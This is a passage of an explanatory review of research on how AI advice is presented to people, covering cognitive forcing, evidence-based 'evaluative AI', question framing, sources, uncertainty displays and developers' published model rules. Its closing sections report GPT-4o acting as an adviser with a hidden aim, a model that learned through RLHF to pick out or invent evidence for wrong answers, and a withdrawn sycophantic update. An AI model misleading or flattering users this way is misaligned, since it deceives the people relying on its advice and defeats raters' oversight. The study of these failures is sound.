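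Under the 2024 text, both articles would apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as admissions.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it properly. This need not mean showing a rationale with every recommendation. Khanna and colleagues, who cite the article, therefore read too much into the Act when they describe it as a mandate for universal explanations and count it as the policy of always explaining. Article 86 entitles the applicant to an explanation, but only after the decision. A university could therefore record the factors behind each recommendation, show the reviewer only what helps with checking the file, and release the rest to auditors and to applicants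 who ask.

Any explanation released to applicants would have to be faithful to how the system scored them. If an applicant's postcode lowered the score and the letter mentions only falling grades, the applicant will send in a corrected transcript and lose the appeal.

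## Which ways of presenting advice keep people critical?

People catch more of an AI's mistakes when they have to think before seeing its answer, or when they get evidence for every option instead of an answer. They usually also reject a little more good advice. Adding questions, sources or warnings to an ordinary answer has worked less consistently, and people often prefer formats that make them less careful.

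### Thinking before seeing the answer

A reviewer who opens a file and finds "reject" with a paragraph of reasons has little need to form their own opinion. Hospitals use checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt such quick judgements, a technique called cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*.

The study's 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then choose a replacement that tasted similar but had fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI got the first step right 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others first had to click a button, give their own answer, or wait 30 seconds. The table gives the results for the first step.

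| | No AI | Explained advice | Explained advice with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right answer when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right answer overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled error recovery, and its three versions did not differ significantly. But on the cases the AI got wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI.

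Overall accuracy hardly changed. Buçinca and colleagues did not report how often people followed correct advice, but their averages imply a fall from about 72% to 67%. That loss of about five points on three quarters of the cases nearly cancels out the 19-point gain on the other quarter. Everyone who had AI help also saw explanations, so the experiment can't show whether forcing would work as well when the AI gives only a prediction.

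This experiment provides only weak evidence that people dislike cognitive forcing, though other researchers often cite it as proof. On a five-point scale, people's wish to use the system averaged 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without, and their trust averaged 3.72 with forcing and 3.91 without. Neither difference was significant, although people did find the forcing versions more complex. The better evidence comes from comparing individuals. Those who liked or trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong.

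Buçinca and colleagues also worried that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy thinking hard. When the AI was wrong, these people got both steps right 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without. For everyone else the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the first step alone, forcing helped both groups about equally.

A pointed question might work better than a delay. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, and planted errors in three of them. Before judging the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's unstated assumptions, and another considered how the result would change if a key step were different. The first group accepted the fewest faulty drafts and the second accepted the most (p = 0.008),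 but neither differed detectably from people who got no questions.

The order reversed when the researchers adjusted for differences between participants, and the questions about assumptions then seemed to make people's feedback less accurate than no questions. The tasks with errors, which people had found harder, also appeared easier after the adjustment. The most likely reason for both reversals is that the statistical model was predicting mistakes rather than correct answers. If so, the adjusted result favours the questions about assumptions.

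Making experts give their own answer before they see an AI's advice can lead them to underuse good advice. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, cite studies in which radiologists who answered first made less use of an AI that was more accurate than they were.

### Evidence without a recommendation

A more radical change is to drop the recommendation. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, calls this approach evaluative AI. The system may rule out unlikely options, but the person decides which of the others to explore and asks for the evidence for and against each. A reviewer would see the evidence for admitting the applicant and for rejecting them. This approach aims to stop people from fixating on the option the AI recommends.

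Le and colleagues tested the idea on 302 people, who judged whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. The evidence came from a formula called the weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = log [*P*(*x* | *h*) / *P*(*x* | not *h*)]

Here *h* is an option, such as "low price", and *x* is a feature, such as the age of the house. If old houses are twice as common among low-priced houses as among the rest, being old has a weight of log 2 towards "low price". A positive weight supports the option and a negative one counts against it.

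One group saw a recommendation with the evidence about it, and a second group saw the evidence about all three prices but no recommendation. The second group agreed with the AI's wrong predictions 53% of the time, compared with 74% for the first, but also disagreed with its right predictions more often (24% of the time, compared with 18%). The second group took no longer, and their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right.

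A third group saw only the evidence about the price the AI predicted, without being told which price that was. They avoided following the AI's wrong predictions about as well as the second group but disagreed with 41% of the correct ones. Many ignored evidence they couldn't connect to an answer and relied on the features of the house instead.

The AI was wrong about half the houses, so these results make any design that leads people to follow it less look better than it would with a more accurate AI. Even if everyone who stopped following a wrong prediction had found the right price, evidence about all three prices would raise accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 76% of the time. The real threshold is lower, because some people would have switched to another wrong price.

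The evidence also came from the same model as the predictions, so it could contain the same mistakes. In a follow-up study, one expensive house had features that all pointed to a medium price, and every participant chose medium.

A later test had discouraging results. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. The table shows the average squared gap between the estimate and the truth, so lower scores are better. Always answering 50% would score 0.25.

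| What people saw | Score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence only on request | 0.230 | 52 |

Evidence on request, the version closest to Miller's proposal, scored worst, though the groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.154). Only 63% of the people who could ask for evidence looked at it every time. When asked how they had decided, people in this group mentioned 1.6 facts about the individuals on average, compared with 3.1 among people who had no AI. People can therefore rely on evidence instead of examining the case themselves, just as they can with a recommendation.

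Differences between the two experiments may explain their results. Le's participants saw some evidence without asking for it. They also compared three options, whereas with only two, evidence for one is evidence against the other. Kornowicz could have missed a modest benefit or harm, because four estimates per person are too few to measure accuracy well. Neither experiment involved professionals making important decisions, the setting Miller had in mind.

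The position paper *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes that several models with different sources and styles of reasoning should supply the evidence and challenge each other's evidence. This could address the problem of a single model repeating its own mistake.

### Questions in place of statements

An AI can also turn its explanation into a question. It might ask the reviewer, "If the final-year grades fell, does it follow that the student became weaker?" instead of saying that falling grades show a weak student. The reviewer then has to work out the answer, and may think of the illness or the foreign grading scale.

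Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, tested AI explanations framed as questions with about 200 people, who judged whether statements on divisive topics were logically sound. People who got questions spotted more of the flawed statements than people who got ordinary explanations or no help. According to the MIT Media Lab, where the project took place, the questions also made people keener to check information against other sources. However, the AI behind the questions was always right, so the experiment can't show whether this format protects people when the questions are misleading.

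Questions did less well in a comparison of six formats. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people chose meals for managing diabetes, first alone, then with an AI's advice, and then with one of the six formats added. Accuracy rose significantly in the group that saw confidence levels (p = 0.004) but not in the group that got questions (p = 0.302). This suggests that questions don't reliably help when people get one with each of twenty decisions, but with only 18 people per group, it doesn't establish that confidence levels work better than questions.

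Questions about the user's preferences, by contrast, don't encourage people to doubt the answer. Zheng and colleagues studied a chatbot that asked such questions before recommending headphones or flats. People then accepted 76% of the correct recommendations unchanged, up from 61%, and 52% of the faulty ones, up from 39%. They spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each recommendation instead of 81, and felt less need to double-check.

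The effect was strongest when the fault concerned a subject the chatbot had asked about. When it had asked whether people wanted to install a smart lock themselves, and then recommended one that would arrive too late, they accepted the faulty recommendation 60% of the time. They accepted it 43% of the time when the fault concerned something the chatbot had not asked about. Once one part of a subject was settled, people seem to have assumed that the rest was too.

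### Sources and documents

Readers can use a source to check a claim without relying on the AI's account, but only if they open the source. Sources helped people reject wrong answers in Kim's experiment, although participants clicked on one only 22% to 28% of the time. The mere presence of a source may therefore have influenced many of them. That is risky because citations can raise trust even when they only weakly support the answer, according to research cited in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026).

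In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants saw eight claims, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. Each claim came with a language model's verdict, how certain the model was, and two documents that participants could open with one click. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group saw reasons for the verdict, a second saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and a third saw no real explanation.

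| | No explanation | Reasons for the verdict | Explanation of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used right verdicts | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 36% | 39% | 32% |
| Participants who opened both documents for every claim | 83% | 57% | 55% |

Participants were much more willing to open these documents than people in earlier studies had been to follow links. They named the documents more often than any other information on the screen as the basis for their decisions.

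Explanations made people less likely to open both documents every time. The group without explanations had the same verdicts, so this supports the idea that reasons can take the place of looking at evidence. But the explanations did not significantly change how often people used wrong verdicts. Warren and colleagues infer that explanations need not cause overreliance when evidence is at hand, but all three groups had the documents, so the experiment did not test what the documents contributed. It could also have missed a rise in overreliance of several percentage points. Participants could reject a verdict without doing any extra work, whereas a busy reviewer who decides to do more research then has to do it.

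The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants tried to guess a document's reliability from its style. Several found documents with statistics more credible. A system that picks documents can therefore mislead users with real evidence if it selects figures that look authoritative but don't settle the question.

### Opposing arguments

Showing readers the case against an answer as well as the case for it has had mixed results so far, though it should help them notice doubts. In Palta and colleagues' experiment, people were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when they saw arguments on both sides than when they saw none. Bansal's highlighting for both possible answers did not improve decisions either. But Srinivasan and Thomason reduced overreliance by showing counter-explanations only to people who trusted the AI highly.

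This may be because a language model told to argue a side will argue it well whether or not that side is right, so readers learn little from comparing two polished paragraphs. In Le's experiment, by contrast, the weights showed weak or negative evidence for a poorly supported price. Showing several sides helps when the strength of each case reflects how likely it is to be right.

### Stated uncertainty and disclaimers

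Bo and colleagues (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a disclaimer about relying on a language model, highlighting of uncertain passages, and advice that left the final answer for the reader to work out. The 400 participants answered law-school questions and estimated quantities in images before and after seeing the model's advice. The three measures reduced overreliance but generally did not make people's reliance more appropriate. In some settings, people even became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice.

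Some forms of warning backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared showing uncertainty for individual words or word fragments, for the relations between pieces of information, and for the whole answer. Marking individual words made people agree with the AI more often. Marking relations made them follow fewer links and do fewer web searches, apparently because they used the AI's account of its doubts instead of checking elsewhere. Unlike the word-level marks, both broader displays made people less confident in their own final answers.

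An uncertainty figure can also sway people when it is uninformative. Warren and colleagues chose claims for which high certainty did not indicate a correct verdict. Participants still used 63% of the verdicts given with high certainty and 47% of those given with low certainty. An uncertainty figure is therefore worth showing only if it predicts the system's errors.

### The recurring trade-off

Most measures that make people follow wrong advice less often also make them follow right advice less often, though the size of the second drop varies a good deal. In the table, each arrow runs from the comparison format to the altered one, and d′ measures how well people told right advice from wrong.

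| Change | Followed wrong advice | Followed right advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing added to explained advice | 64% → 48% | 72% → 67% | 0.22 → 0.49 |
| Evidence about every option replaces a recommendation | 74% → 53% | 82% → 76% | 0.28 → 0.61 |
| Recommendation hidden, but its evidence still shown | 74% → 54% | 82% → 59% | 0.28 → 0.12 |
| Questions about the user's preferences added | 39% → 52% | 61% → 76% | 0.56 → 0.66 |
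| Reasons for the verdict added to documents | 36% → 39% | 73% → 76% | 0.98 → 0.98 |

Cognitive forcing and evidence about every option roughly doubled people's ability to tell good advice from bad, though from a low level, so both seem to have done more than make people warier. Hiding the recommendation alone made people warier and worse at telling good advice from bad. The last two changes mostly made people more willing to accept whatever advice they got.

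These values of d′ are rough because they come from group averages, and the figures for right advice with cognitive forcing are estimates. In Le's experiment, people counted as following the prediction if they agreed with it, even in groups that could not see it. Some of the rise in d′ may also reflect people's own skill at the task rather than their being better at spotting the AI's errors. A rise of that kind may still be worth having, but it helps only people who can do the task.

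Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the AI's accuracy and on how serious each kind of mistake is. If the screening system is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who rejects five percentage points more of its good advice has to catch 95 percentage points more of its errors to make as many correct decisions as before. If wrongly rejecting a strong applicant matters ten times as much as admitting a weak one, the same obstacle could help when the system recommends rejection and do harm when it recommends admission. A university could therefore ask reviewers for a first opinion only on files the system has marked "reject".

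People's preferences are a poor guide to which format keeps them critical. Participants in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues rated the question about changing a step as more helpful than the question about assumptions, although they accepted faulty drafts more often with it. Zheng's participants were more satisfied with the chatbot whose errors they missed more often. But in Cohen and colleagues' study of law-school questions, people gave their highest ratings to the language model's explanations, which also helped them most. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a guide for designers, warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises testing them with a system's actual users.

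### What developers tell their models to do

So far, screen designers have chosen how advice is presented. In a chatbot, the wording of an answer, how confident it sounds and whether it mentions opposing arguments depend on the model. Two leading developers publish rules for how their models should present answers.

Anthropic calls its rules for Claude a constitution. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and acknowledge when it doesn't know. It may change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. It should offer balanced perspectives where relevant, be wary of promoting its own views, and encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who wants working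 code, for example, may not want a lesson in programming.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid the assistant to steer users towards its own agenda, whether through manipulation, selective emphasis or leaving out relevant facts. The assistant should help people make their own best decisions and not flatter them. The Model Spec is more specific than the constitution about confidence. The assistant should state its uncertainty when this would affect what the user does, and a confident wrong answer ranks as the worst outcome, below a hedged wrong answer and no answer.

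Both sets of rules would forbid the adviser with a hidden aim that Sabour and colleagues studied. But GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played that role when the researchers told it to, so publishing a rule does not guarantee that a model will follow it. The rules against manipulation would also have changed little in the experiment by Herdagdelen and colleagues, where the AI agent argued honestly for the method it favoured. Nor does a model break those rules when it honestly gives plausible reasons for a wrong answer. For ordinary errors, the rules on confidence matter most, and they help only as far as the model can detect when it is likely to be wrong.

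Neither document cites an experiment on users' decisions. A suitable test would randomly assign people to a model trained on the rules or to the same model without that training, then compare how often each group follows right and wrong advice. Checking whether the model's replies follow the rules is easier, but it would not show whether a hedged paragraph makes readers more critical than a blunt one does.

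### Training on approval

Developers also train models by having people compare or rate their answers, which makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. This can work against the rules, because raters who can't tell whether an answer is right will reward the one that convinces them. The experiments on formats suggest how this could go wrong. A developer who used Zheng's satisfaction ratings to choose between the two chatbots would have picked the one whose mistakes people accepted more often.

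In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested the effect of such training, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They gave people only a few minutes to judge each answer from a model before and after the training. Afterwards the model was no better at the tasks, but it was better at convincing people that it had done them correctly. People approved wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 on programming problems. Although nobody had instructed it to mislead, the model had learned to pick out or invent evidence for wrong answers to the questions about texts, and to argue for them more consistently.

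The raters' lack of time was part of the cause. People who could check each answer properly would have rewarded different behaviour, but chatbot users can seldom do this. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. The company later said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that kept such behaviour in check.
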